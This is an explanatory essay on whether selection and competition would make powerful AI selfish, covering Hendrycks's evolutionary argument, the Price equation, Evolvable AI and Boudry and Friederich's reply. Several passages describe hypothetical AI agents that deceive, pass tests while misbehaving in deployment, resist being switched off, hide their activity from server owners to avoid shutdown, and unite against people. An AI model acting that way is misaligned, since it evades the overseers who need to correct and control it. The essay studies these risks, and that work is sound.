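# Does selfishness win resources and influence, and would a powerful AI therefore be selfish?

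## The argument and its terms

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether and why a powerful system would turn against human interests. One explanation borrows from biology and economics. On this view, agents that look after themselves at others' expense tend to gain more money, territory, offspring or power than agents that don't. The most powerful AI systems will therefore be selfish, and a selfish system far more capable than any person will have no reason to care what happens to people. Part of the argument's appeal is that ordinary competition among firms and governments would be enough to produce such a system, even if nobody set out to build a malicious one.

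The argument has four premises:

1. Selfish strategies gain more resources and influence than unselfish ones.
2. Powerful AI systems will come from a process that rewards such gains.
3. Powerful AI systems will therefore have selfish goals.
4. A superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person in almost every kind of thinking) with selfish goals would disregard human welfare.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, defends a similar argument, but he uses "selfish" to describe a system's behavior, not its intentions. The difference matters because premises 1 and 2 are about what systems do and what they get for it, while premise 3 is about what they want.

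### Selfish behaviour, selfish goals and indifference

Selfish behaviour is behaviour that increases an agent's own resources, survival or copies at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. A selfish goal is a final goal that concerns only the agent's own survival, resources, power or copies. An altruistic goal is a final goal that includes the welfare of others. Indifference means giving no weight to the welfare of others, without wishing them harm.

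Suppose a program trades shares for an investment fund and was trained to raise the fund's profit. It has found a pattern of orders that makes smaller funds lose money until they close, so the investment fund gives it more capital and runs more copies of it. The program's behaviour is selfish, but it has no attitude to its own future, and nothing in its workings would treat being switched off as a loss.

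An agent that wants only to survive has a selfish goal, but an observer might see no selfish behaviour from it for years. As long as people keep running the systems they find helpful, its best plan is to be helpful, and its record could look much less selfish than the trading program's.

An agent could want only to prove theorems. It would place no final value on its own survival or wealth, and would delete itself if that got more theorems proved. But proving theorems takes computers, which need electricity and space, and people live on the land where the computers would go. The agent would take the land, not out of ill will, but because it gives no weight to those people's welfare. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses an agent that only calculates the digits of pi to make the same point, that resources are useful for almost any goal.

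Taking the land is also selfish behaviour by the definitions above, so the trading program and the theorem-prover both behave selfishly without having a selfish goal. The only agent with a selfish goal is behaving well for now.

Selfish goals imply indifference, because an agent whose final goals concern only itself has no final goal that concerns anyone else. But the theorem-prover is indifferent without having selfish goals. A critic who refutes premise 3 has therefore not shown that powerful AI is safe, since an indifferent system could do the same damage as a selfish one.

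Whether premise 4 is true also depends on what "disregard" means. The premise is true by definition if the word means giving no weight to human welfare, but if it means acting against human welfare, the premise needs the further assumption that the superintelligence would gain by doing so. Bostrom allows that people might arrange things so that an agent gets the most digits of pi by promoting human welfare. He worries that the agent would act against them once it expected more digits from a world without people.

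### Two routes to a selfish AI

A selfish AI might come about through selection, meaning any process that keeps, copies or enlarges some variants more than others because of their traits. Suppose a hundred firms each run a slightly different purchasing agent, and a few agents happen to mislead suppliers about what rival suppliers have offered. Those firms make more money, other firms copy their agents, and after several rounds most purchasing agents in the industry mislead suppliers. This could happen without any agent, and perhaps without any manager, working out that misleading suppliers is profitable.

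Or a single agent might reason its way to selfishness after seeing that selfish agents do well. It could easily adopt selfish behaviour as a means to its existing goals, as the theorem-prover does. It would be much stranger for it to adopt a selfish final goal, because it can only judge that change by the goals it already has. If a theorem-prover rewired itself to care only about its own survival, its computers would go to a successor that proved theorems only when convenient, which is a bad result by the theorem-prover's current standard.

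Bostrom therefore thinks that nearly any agent has reason to preserve its final goals. For software that can copy itself or switch bodies, he considers this more fundamental than survival. But he allows that an agent might change its goals to impress others who can inspect them, to satisfy other parties' preferences about its goals, because it already wants to become a certain kind of agent, or to save storage space by dropping part of a goal that hardly ever matters. None of these reasons leads to selfishness in particular, and his example of the first leads away from it. An agent that others would not otherwise trust might make keeping its commitments a final goal, and let them verify this, so that they will make deals with it.

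In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry finds it strange that the evolutionary argument has received so little attention. He points out that selection has a proven record of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works on software as well as on living things. He thinks the rival idea, that enough intelligence brings a drive for self-preservation and dominance, relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Boudry concedes this much to the evolutionary argument even though he rejects its conclusion that AI will turn out selfish. He seems right about selfish *goals*. The rival idea is less weak as an account of selfish behaviour, since the theorem-prover needs only to work out that land is useful.

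### What selfishness earns: the prisoner's dilemma

Premise 1 sounds like common sense. Game theorists have a standard way of testing it, the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story that made it famous, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the story, the police question two accomplices separately. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent, or defect by confessing in the hope of a lighter sentence.

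Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the game these payoffs, with A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Any game counts as a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs have this order (5 > 3 > 1 > 0) and if mutual cooperation gives each player more than the average of exploiting and being exploited. That average is 2.5 here, so players who take turns exploiting each other score less than players who always cooperate.

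The points in the table stand for whatever each player cares about, so the players need not be selfish. Axelrod remarks that a sister's self-interest can include her brother's welfare without removing every conflict between them. Two charities competing for the same donors could face these payoffs, and so could a theorem-prover and an agent that wants only to make paperclips. A player's defection is therefore poor evidence that its goal is selfish.

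In a single round, premise 1 looks strong: a defector who meets a cooperator walks away with 5 points to the other's 0. Repetition changes the sums. Suppose A and B expect to keep meeting, and each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, because the relationship might end and because people prefer their gains early. Let B play "tit for tat", which means cooperating in the first round and afterwards copying whatever A did last. If A always defects, A gets 5 points once and then a string of discounted 1s:

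5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 14

B gets 0 in the first round and the same string afterwards, for a total of 9. So A has beaten B. But had A always cooperated, each of them would have made

3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30

The constant defector wins the match 14 to 9 but earns less than half of what it could have. Axelrod also shows how easily defection can become the better strategy. If each round counts for only 30 per cent as much as the one before, constant defection against tit for tat earns 5.4 points, while constant cooperation earns 4.3.

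"Gaining more" can thus mean earning more than an opponent or earning a large total, and premise 1 blurs the two by grouping resources with influence. The value of resources depends mostly on their amount, since thirty tonnes of steel build the same bridge however much steel the neighbours have. Influence more often depends on rank, because whoever has more wins the election or the war. When two rivals compete for one prize, a score of 14 to 9 may be all that matters. In a market with thousands of traders, an agent has to keep up with everyone, including pairs of cooperators elsewhere who earn 30 points each. Premise 1 could easily be true for the two rivals and false for the market.

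### Thrasymachus, the Foole and Butler's machines

Philosophers argued over premise 1 long before computers existed. In Book 1 of Plato's *Republic*, the orator Thrasymachus tells Socrates that the just man always loses to the unjust. The just man gets less from a partnership, pays more tax on the same income, and neglects his own affairs when he holds office. The tyrant, he says, does best of all, by robbing and enslaving a whole city. Socrates later replies that even a gang of thieves needs some justice among its members, because completely unjust people would turn on one another and be unable to act together.

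Thomas Hobbes took up the harder case in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651). A character he calls the Foole admits that breaking an agreement is unjust but asks whether it might still be reasonable, above all when the gain would put a man beyond the power of everyone else. Hobbes answers that nobody can survive by his own strength or wit without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can stay in their society only if they accept him by mistake, which he cannot count on. This is a good answer for human beings, whom Hobbes in the same chapter takes to be equals in the state of nature, but it would not settle the Foole's question for a superintelligence that needed no allies.

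Samuel Butler extended the discussion to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He thought that people were creating their own successors, and that machines had evolved through their usefulness to people, much as plants and animals evolve through natural selection. He expected machines to gain supremacy over the earth but to have no avarice or ambition. They would treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He granted that machines might eventually reproduce without help, and he ended by calling for all machines to be destroyed.

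### The four views

Hendrycks and others who expect selection to make powerful AI selfish accept nearly all of the argument. They think competition will gradually weaken whatever control people try to keep, and that the systems that end up with the most influence will be those that put their own spread ahead of human interests.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich dispute premise 2. They argue that developers do much of the selecting and need not select for selfishness. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares this selection to the domestication of dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. He and Hendrycks disagree about how much of that control developers would keep in a commercial race, and about what would happen if AI systems began to design their own successors.

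Those who believe that cooperators outcompete selfish agents reject premise 1. They argue that the winners are conditional cooperators, which cooperate with agents they expect to cooperate and defect against the rest. The success of this strategy depends largely on whether the agents will meet again, whether they can tell a cooperator from a cheat, and whether the strongest agent still needs the others.

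One can also accept that selfish behaviour wins and still reject the step to premise 3. If an agent with almost any final goal has reason to gather resources, we can infer little about its goal from its success. People who hold this view can be as worried as Hendrycks, because the theorem-prover has a use for the land too. They can also be quite hopeful, because an agent with altruistic goals also has reason to gather resources. They disagree with him about whether selection shapes an agent's final goals or only its behaviour.

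People disagree about premise 4 along different lines. Butler expected kindness from machines that needed people. It is an open question whether a superintelligence would gain anything by treating people well once it no longer needed them.

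## The view that selection will make powerful AI selfish

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, expects many AI agents to gain power gradually, whereas many writers on AI risk have imagined a single system that escapes from a laboratory and seizes power almost overnight. He expects firms, armies and private users to run many different agents, and to hand them more work each year because they are cheaper and faster than people. At first somebody will check the results. After months without a mistake, checking will look like a waste of money, and a firm that used to tell its agent exactly which advertisements to write will tell it to plan the next campaign. The agent will need a bank account for that, and eventually the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to delegate will lose business to competitors that do.

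Hendrycks thinks firms will tend to keep and copy agents that deceive people when it is useful, gather power, and make themselves hard to switch off.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Natural selection can happen without genes or even living things. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it, and Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three.

The first condition is variation, which means that individuals must differ in their traits. An army, a bank and a student want different things from an agent, so each will adapt a general model and give it different rules. Hendrycks adds that varied groups of models make better decisions than single models and are less likely to fail all at once, which gives developers another reason to build many. His argument would not apply if one system pulled so far ahead that it had no rivals, because selection needs a population.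 If most agents ran on models from the same few companies, they would vary less than their number suggests.

Retention means that each generation resembles the one before. Developers adjust last year's model, reuse its training data and imitate their rivals' designs. None of this is biological reproduction. Biologists have generally assumed that natural selection requires reproduction, but Hendrycks thinks resemblance is enough. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* gives him some support, with simulations of natural selection among units that never reproduce.

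Differential fitness means that some variants spread faster than others. Useful agents will spread, but so will agents that only seem useful, since people can reward only the answers they believe to be right. Suppose a firm runs two agents. A manager could delete one with a click, but the other has taken over the payroll, and deleting it would leave the staff without wages for a month. The firm is much more likely to keep the payroll agent, whether or not it does better work.

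Hendrycks also expects agents with weaker side-constraints to do better. A side-constraint is a rule about how an agent may pursue its goal, such as "never break the law". A less responsible firm might replace that rule with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the weaker rule can do everything the other agent can and more, so if it chooses well, it should never do worse.

Suppose a fraud would earn a firm £1 million if it stayed secret, but would earn nothing and bring a £5 million fine if it were discovered. If one such fraud in ten is discovered, the expected gain is £900,000 − £500,000 = £400,000, so the agent with the weaker rule commits the fraud and, on average, earns more than the other. If one in five is discovered, the expected loss is £1,000,000 − £800,000 = £200,000, so both agents obey the law and neither gains an advantage. The weaker rule therefore helps only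 where enforcement is poor. It could even be a handicap if customers or partners knew about it and took their business elsewhere.

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's examples include languages, musical genres and car designs, and few people worry about how these evolve. He replies that a car design is not an agent, and that a political party, another of his examples, cannot exist without people. AI agents could act for themselves, and might one day manage without us. This is a good reason to take their evolution more seriously than that of cars, but it doesn't establish how strong the selection will be or what it will favour. In lecture slides for a course on AI safety, Hendrycks calls his argument "a question of degree". He expects strong selection pressure because there will be many kinds of agent, intense competition and very frequent new versions.

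Hendrycks relies mainly on animals to argue that selection favors selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because a lioness without cubs is ready to mate sooner. A male with a gene that made him care for every cub would leave fewer descendants, and the gene would soon disappear. But animals also often cooperate, and Hendrycks has to explain why this wouldn't carry over to AI.

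### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Hendrycks appeals to it because it contains nothing about genes or biology, though he doesn't write it out. In symbols it is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, and w is its fitness, the number of copies it leaves. A bar marks an average over the population, and Δ marks a change. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. E(w Δz) is the average difference in the trait between individuals and their copies, weighted by fitness. In words, the change in the average trait, multiplied by average fitness, equals the effect of selection plus the effect of imperfect copying.

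Suppose a market contains 1,000 AI agents, of which 100 are unscrupulous. The unscrupulous agents increase by 10 per cent each round, while the other 900 stay constant. Let z be 1 for an unscrupulous agent and 0 for any other, so that the average of z is the unscrupulous share, 0.1. If all copies are perfect, E(w Δz) is zero. Average fitness is

w̄ = (0.1 × 1.1) + (0.9 × 1) = 1.01

The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z:

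Cov(w, z) = (0.1 × 1.1) − (1.01 × 0.1) = 0.009

Dividing by average fitness gives the change in the unscrupulous share:

Δz̄ = 0.009 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 0.0089

The unscrupulous agents' share rises from 10 to about 10.9 per cent, since they are now 110 of the 1,010 agents. After 23 rounds there are about 895 unscrupulous agents and 900 others. The unscrupulous agents become a majority in round 24 and make up more than 91 per cent by round 48.

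All 900 scrupulous agents are still in business, and each has at least as many resources as before. But they have lost influence as a group, because they used to run the market and are now a small minority in it.

The 10 per cent figure is invented, and how fast the unscrupulous agents spread depends heavily on it. With growth of 1 per cent a round, they would take 221 rounds to become the majority. A positive covariance also doesn't prove that being unscrupulous helps agents spread, since unscrupulous agents might spread faster merely because richer firms happen to own them. Hendrycks therefore adds a requirement from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that the trait must help cause the difference in fitness.

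The copying term can include people's efforts to correct the agents. If overseers find and repair 5 per cent of the unscrupulous agents after each round, E(w Δz) in the first round is 0.1 × 1.1 × (−0.05) = −0.0055, and the unscrupulous share rises by only 0.35 points. It eventually levels off at 45 per cent. If the overseers repair 10 per cent each round, the share falls every round from the start. So a steady advantage doesn't guarantee that unscrupulous agents take over, because people's corrections can offset it.

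### Why people might fail to correct it

Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on developers' control over AI, since developers could decline to copy agents that behave badly. Hendrycks thinks competition will leave developers little real choice. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe people's influence over the selection of AI as only nominal. They point to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which also decided that it had to sell products. Both cases show that competition can change a company's plans, but they are weaker evidence about which traits the company will select in its models, because customers also pay for honesty and reliability.

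Hendrycks even sets aside the distinction between artificial and natural selection. He thinks that if a manager chooses the more ruthless agent because the firm would otherwise fail, we may as well call it selection by the market. This is persuasive when every firm is close to failure, but a firm has more freedom to choose a less ruthless agent if it has large profits or if its rivals all have to obey the same regulations.

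Agents might also hide the traits that people are trying to remove. Hendrycks borrows a point from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that human societies have punished predatory people for thousands of generations without eliminating them. Such people behave well when they would probably be caught, so their inclinations survive and pass to their children. Volkswagen's software similarly reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road. An AI agent that could tell a test from real work could pass every test. If tests caught all the clumsy liars and none of the careful ones, any liars left would eventually be careful ones.

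Speed also matters. Twenty-four rounds would take twenty-four years if agents changed once a year, which might give governments time to respond, but less than a month if they changed once a day. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, especially once AI systems design and choose their own successors. Developers would then no longer make the repairs in the example, or would rely on other AI systems to make them.

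The closest his paper comes to historical evidence is a comparison of three generations of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, taught itself chess and could have beaten Deep Blue easily, but nobody could inspect its reasons for a move in the same way. Large language models then developed abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. At each step, developers gave up some understanding in return for better performance. This supports his claim that competition can erode safety, but an opaque program need not be selfish, and AlphaZero's opacity did not lead it to do anything harmful.

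### From selfish behaviour to selfish goals

Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour broadly. By his standard, an AI system behaves selfishly if it automates a job and puts people out of work, even if it has no concept of a person. It also behaves selfishly if it charms its users enough that they protest against its deletion, or if it helps engineers build a more capable successor that is harder to understand. A spreadsheet that replaced clerks would meet the same standard. It is easy to believe that AI will be selfish in this broad sense, but less clear why that should lead to catastrophe. His argument for catastrophe relies on a much shorter list of traits, mainly deception, power-seeking and resistance to being turned off.

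Hendrycks's idea of selfishness also extends beyond the individual. He treats an agent as a carrier of information and asks whether its behaviour makes that information spread. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but it protects relatives that share its genes. Similarly, an AI agent might delete itself to help a thousand copies survive. Hendrycks would call it selfish if the copies' success left people worse off. He also calls AI systems selfish if they are altruistic towards one another but not towards people.

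In one passage, Hendrycks extends his argument from behaviour to goals. He supposes that some AI systems can edit their own values, and that a few come to value fitness directly. Systems that care only about spreading should gradually take over, because those that also care about beauty or friendship will sometimes spend resources on them. He calls this *fitness convergence* and thinks that competition would eventually eliminate every other value.

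Bostrom's point that an agent has little reason to change its final goals is only a partial answer. Most agents might refuse to edit their values, but selection could still act on the few that edited theirs by mistake or because a developer told them to. However, selection would favor those few only if they spread more than the others, and the theorem-prover could spread itself just as hard for as long as spreading helped it prove more theorems later. Fitness convergence therefore requires the other goal to make an agent spread less at some point, for example when the theorem-prover stops expanding to work on its theorems.

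### Why the usual sources of cooperation might not help

Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and sterile ants spend their lives serving a queen. If natural selection produced this cooperation, selection might also produce AI systems that are kind to people. Hendrycks replies by asking what conditions lead selection to favor each form of cooperation, and whether people could provide those conditions.

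*Direct reciprocity* is cooperation with someone who is likely to return the favour. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it can benefit even selfish agents if the favours are worth having. Hendrycks accepts that it might work between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. But he thinks people will have too little to offer once the systems are far more capable, just as we seldom cooperate with ravens because they can do little for us. In his lecture slides he also says that trade with people becomes less and less useful to AI systems as they advance. The comparison is suggestive, but unlike ravens, people can negotiate, sign contracts and own power stations. Whether a superintelligence would still gain from trading with people also depends on its costs of trading, which economists have tried to model.

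*Indirect reciprocity* works through reputation. When an agent helps someone in need, others who hear of it become more willing to help that agent in future. Hendrycks gives the same answer here as for direct reciprocity, but it fits less well, because the reward comes from the onlookers and could be large even if the person who was helped had nothing to give. If AI systems judged one another by how they treated the weak, people might have some protection. But AI systems might not care how others treated humans, just as most people would do business with someone who eats beef.

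*Kin selection* favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Hendrycks's paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. Saving a person would not preserve an AI system's code. He observes that we are far more closely related to cows than to any AI system, and that cows have not benefited much from their relationship with us. Copies of the same model would be more closely related than siblings are, so kin selection could easily unite AI systems against people.

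*Group selection* favours traits that help a group beat other groups. Charles Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. People could benefit from group selection if groups of people and AI systems beat groups of AI systems alone. Mixed groups might win early on, since people and machines can be good at different things. Hendrycks expects this advantage to disappear as AI improves. He compares a mixed group to a jury of adults and toddlers, which is more varied than a jury of adults but doesn't reach better verdicts. Group selection can also make outsiders' lives worse. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within a troop and attack their neighbours.

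All four replies depend on people becoming nearly useless to AI systems or remaining too unlike them. This is more plausible for a superintelligence than for the systems that come before it, and Hendrycks doesn't estimate how much time would pass between the two. Over decades, people could build institutions that continued to protect them later, but a year would probably be too short.

### Whether reasoning would make AI moral

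A more hopeful idea is that very intelligent agents would work out what is right, and do it. The philosopher Peter Singer has described how people gradually extended moral concern from the family and the tribe to other nations and races. If reasoning drove that process, better reasoners might go further. Hendrycks considers this possible, but thinks that we could rely on it only if we were confident of three premises:

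1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
2. The true moral claims would be good for people if AI systems acted on them.
3. AI systems that know about morality will act on it in preference to other considerations.

Philosophers still disagree about the first premise, and the second could be false even if the first is true. A utilitarian AI system would try to produce as much pleasure as possible, and it might conclude that digital minds produce more pleasure than humans from the same space and energy. A follower of Immanuel Kant's ethics would refuse to kill or deceive people, but might do little to help them live well. John Rawls asked people to design a society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. They would probably protect its worst-off members, but people who try this exercise rarely consider that they might be animals, such as cows,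 and an AI system might overlook humans just as easily.

On the third premise, Hendrycks and colleagues point to human sociopaths, who may understand morality perfectly well and still ignore it. Someone who thinks the first premise is 70 per cent likely, and each later premise 70 per cent likely if the earlier ones are true, would put the chance that all three are true at about 34 per cent.

This is a strong case against relying on moral reasoning for safety, but it is no reason to expect AI to be immoral. An AI system could treat people well even if not all three premises were true. For example, its developers might have trained it to care about people, whether or not there are moral truths. A moral AI system would still have to compete, though. If it refused profitable frauds while its rivals committed them, the argument about side-constraints would apply to it, wherever its morals came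 from.

### Remedies

Hendrycks doesn't think selection makes disaster inevitable. He proposes several partial defences, hoping that each will cover gaps in the others. Developers could have an AI system consult a simulated parliament whose members represent different moral theories, so that no single theory governs everything it does. They could add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that vetoes immoral actions, and improve the tools for examining what goes on inside a model. Groups of AI systems with different goals could also join people in restraining any system that tried to dominate. Hendrycks calls such a group an AI Leviathan. He admits that it would be useless against a system stronger than all the rest combined, and catastrophic if its members turned on people together.

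He also wants governments to regulate AI development, as they regulate aircraft design, and to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. He advises against giving AI systems legal rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems continue. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of a later textbook by Hendrycks, repeats the expectation that AI systems will become selfish by default.

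### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the theoretical biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve, and they think current trends may soon produce such systems. *Evolvable AI* starts from methods that engineers already use to evolve software on purpose, whereas Hendrycks's main examples of evolution outside biology, such as web browsers and ideologies, developed without anyone setting out to make them evolve.

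Their abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reprints, lists evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, learning rules that improve themselves, agents that reward and deploy themselves, and AI systems that write code for robots and other software. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives Promptbreeder as one example. In Promptbreeder, a language model writes many versions of an instruction, a program scores each version on a set of problems, and the next round builds on the better versions. The model also rewrites the instructions it uses to produce new versions, so the way it produces variation evolves too.

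This is selection by Lewontin's standard, but people control it closely. They choose the problems and the scoring, and the evolving instructions can't do anything outside the experiment. An agent that scored its own results and installed its own copies on new machines wouldn't need people for either step.

This difference is central to the paper. In the abstract at The Living Library, the three researchers distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Suppose an agent earns money online and can rent servers to run copies of itself. One version earns more than its servers cost, so it can afford more copies. Another hides its activity from the company that owns the servers, so the company shuts down fewer of its copies. Both versions would become more common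 without anyone's approval. Selection in an ecosystem favors whatever keeps copies running, and being useful to people is only one way to do that.

A breeder scenario can be unsafe because people can control every breeding decision for a while and still breed something that they can't control later. In a release about the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary contrasts AI with farm animals, which people have bred for many traits without losing control of them. According to the release, developers are likely to select AI for cognitive capacity, as measured by benchmarks, and this may erode control. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but selecting a model for planning and programming could also make it better at evading its overseers. This difference gives Hendrycks a useful answer to the comparison with domestication.

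According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, the paper warns that AI could depart from human goals well before it matches people at every task. A program that copied itself efficiently would use energy and computing power, and would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. It could do great damage without being clever, as viruses do. This widens the argument considerably, because Hendrycks's reasons for expecting cooperation to fail mostly concern systems far more capable than people. It also weakens the argument in one respect, because people would have a much better chance of finding and stopping a program less capable than they are.

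The threat in the paper's subtitle is "a new major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith used "major transition" for a rare event that changes how life is organised or how it stores and passes on information. Examples include the evolution of multicellular organisms from single cells and of insect colonies from solitary insects. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. If AI systems began to evolve independently, natural selection would act on software as well as genes, and the three researchers suggest that this might amount to "Life 2.0".

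A transition could unite AI and people rather than set them against each other. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a proposal by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that people and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once merged to form the ancestor of all complex cells. The institute acknowledges that this is speculative, but it points to a gap in Hendrycks's reply about group selection, where he assumes that AI systems would do better by breaking away from people. The descendants of one of those microbes now live inside our cells and can't survive outside them. If AI systems came to depend on people to that extent, breaking away would be fatal to them, although people might not have much say after a merger either.

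*Evolvable AI* also gives different practical advice from Hendrycks. He sees little difference between natural and artificial selection, so his main recommendation is to reduce competition, which would require rival companies and governments to cooperate on an unprecedented scale. The three researchers think it matters a great deal who controls reproduction, which gives regulators a more specific target. They propose restricting AI systems' ability to replicate, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that deception and loss of control no longer bring an advantage. In terms of the Price equation, restricting replication limits how much more an unscrupulous agent can multiply than its rivals, even if nobody manages to fix the agent itself.

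Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but too vague for regulators. They want a measurable test of when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need such controls. The line would be hard to draw in practice, because a company might approve every new version of an agent but rely on another AI system to recommend which version to approve.

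In his own comment on the paper, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but he thought the paper overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement of environmental principles. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is a good argument for cheap measures, such as recording which AI systems can copy themselves. It is less convincing for expensive ones, because whether they are cost-effective depends partly on how likely the damage is, which Boudry disputes.

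## The view that developers select AI systems and need not select for selfishness

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people who fear a power-hungry AI are projecting human drives onto machines. They said that AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave people a survival instinct, so their intelligence isn't tied to survival and can serve whatever goals people set. *Instrumental succession* (2026) similarly contrasts human minds, which evolved to help genes replicate, with AI systems, which engineers built.

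Hendrycks challenges this because he thinks AI systems are going through natural selection now. Boudry took the argument seriously because he had always assumed that selection was the most likely source of selfishness. He answered it with Friederich, a philosopher who was more worried about AI than Boudry was. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but deny that this makes selfish AI likely.

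### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Peter Godfrey-Smith treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" according to features such as how faithfully their members copy themselves, whether small changes in design make small differences to success, and whether individuals succeed through their own traits or by luck. Animals that inherit their genes from two parents, with a few random mutations, are a clear case. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves without mutating. Empires are also marginal because they don't have offspring, although they expand or collapse partly because of their traits.

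Boudry and Friederich point out that AI systems differ from animals in several of these respects. Developers borrow ideas from rival firms, so one model may get its features from dozens of earlier systems. A new model can be completely redesigned, whereas animals mostly change in small steps. Above all, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they choose which versions to keep.

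Borrowing traits supports this view less than foresight does, because harmful traits can be borrowed too. Bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which makes antibiotic resistance spread faster. A trick for misleading suppliers would also spread faster if every firm could copy it from its rivals. The argument therefore depends mostly on the choices people make.

### Dogs and the two senses of natural selection

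Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. Dog breeders have had much more control. In many breeds they kept the friendly, obedient animals and killed or refused to breed the ones that attacked people.

Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others because of their traits. Dog breeding therefore meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolf evolution does, yet it has produced animals that Boudry and Friederich call the very opposite of selfish. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". They argue that he shows AI development meets Lewontin's minimal definition, but that his conclusion that AI will be selfish requires blind selection, in which no agent with foresight chooses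 which variants continue.

The charge is fair. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. That is true of whether a population will evolve, but the difference does matter for what it will evolve into. He can still argue that market competition leaves developers no real choice, but he would need evidence that Lewontin's conditions can't provide.

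Boudry and Friederich also argue that it is misleading to call every successful variant selfish. We could say that cocker spaniels' genes use floppy ears and soft fur to manipulate people into breeding more cocker spaniels. That isn't strictly false, but we already understand why people breed dogs they find cute, and the description gives us no reason to fear spaniels. They think talk of selfish genes is useful mainly when nobody is choosing which variants reproduce.

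Domestication does not make AI safe, and proponents of this view don't claim that it does. People bred the American Bully XL, a dog that sometimes attacks its owners. An army could breed AI systems to kill as efficiently as possible while keeping complete control over which versions it copied.

### How much control is enough

Take again the invented market in which 100 unscrupulous agents grow by 10 per cent a round while 900 others stay constant. Suppose developers detect and delete a fraction r of the unscrupulous agents after each round. The number of unscrupulous agents is then multiplied each round by

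1.1 × (1 − r)

This is less than 1 when r exceeds 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.091. If developers remove more than about 9.1 per cent of the unscrupulous agents each round, the 10 per cent growth advantage becomes a loss.

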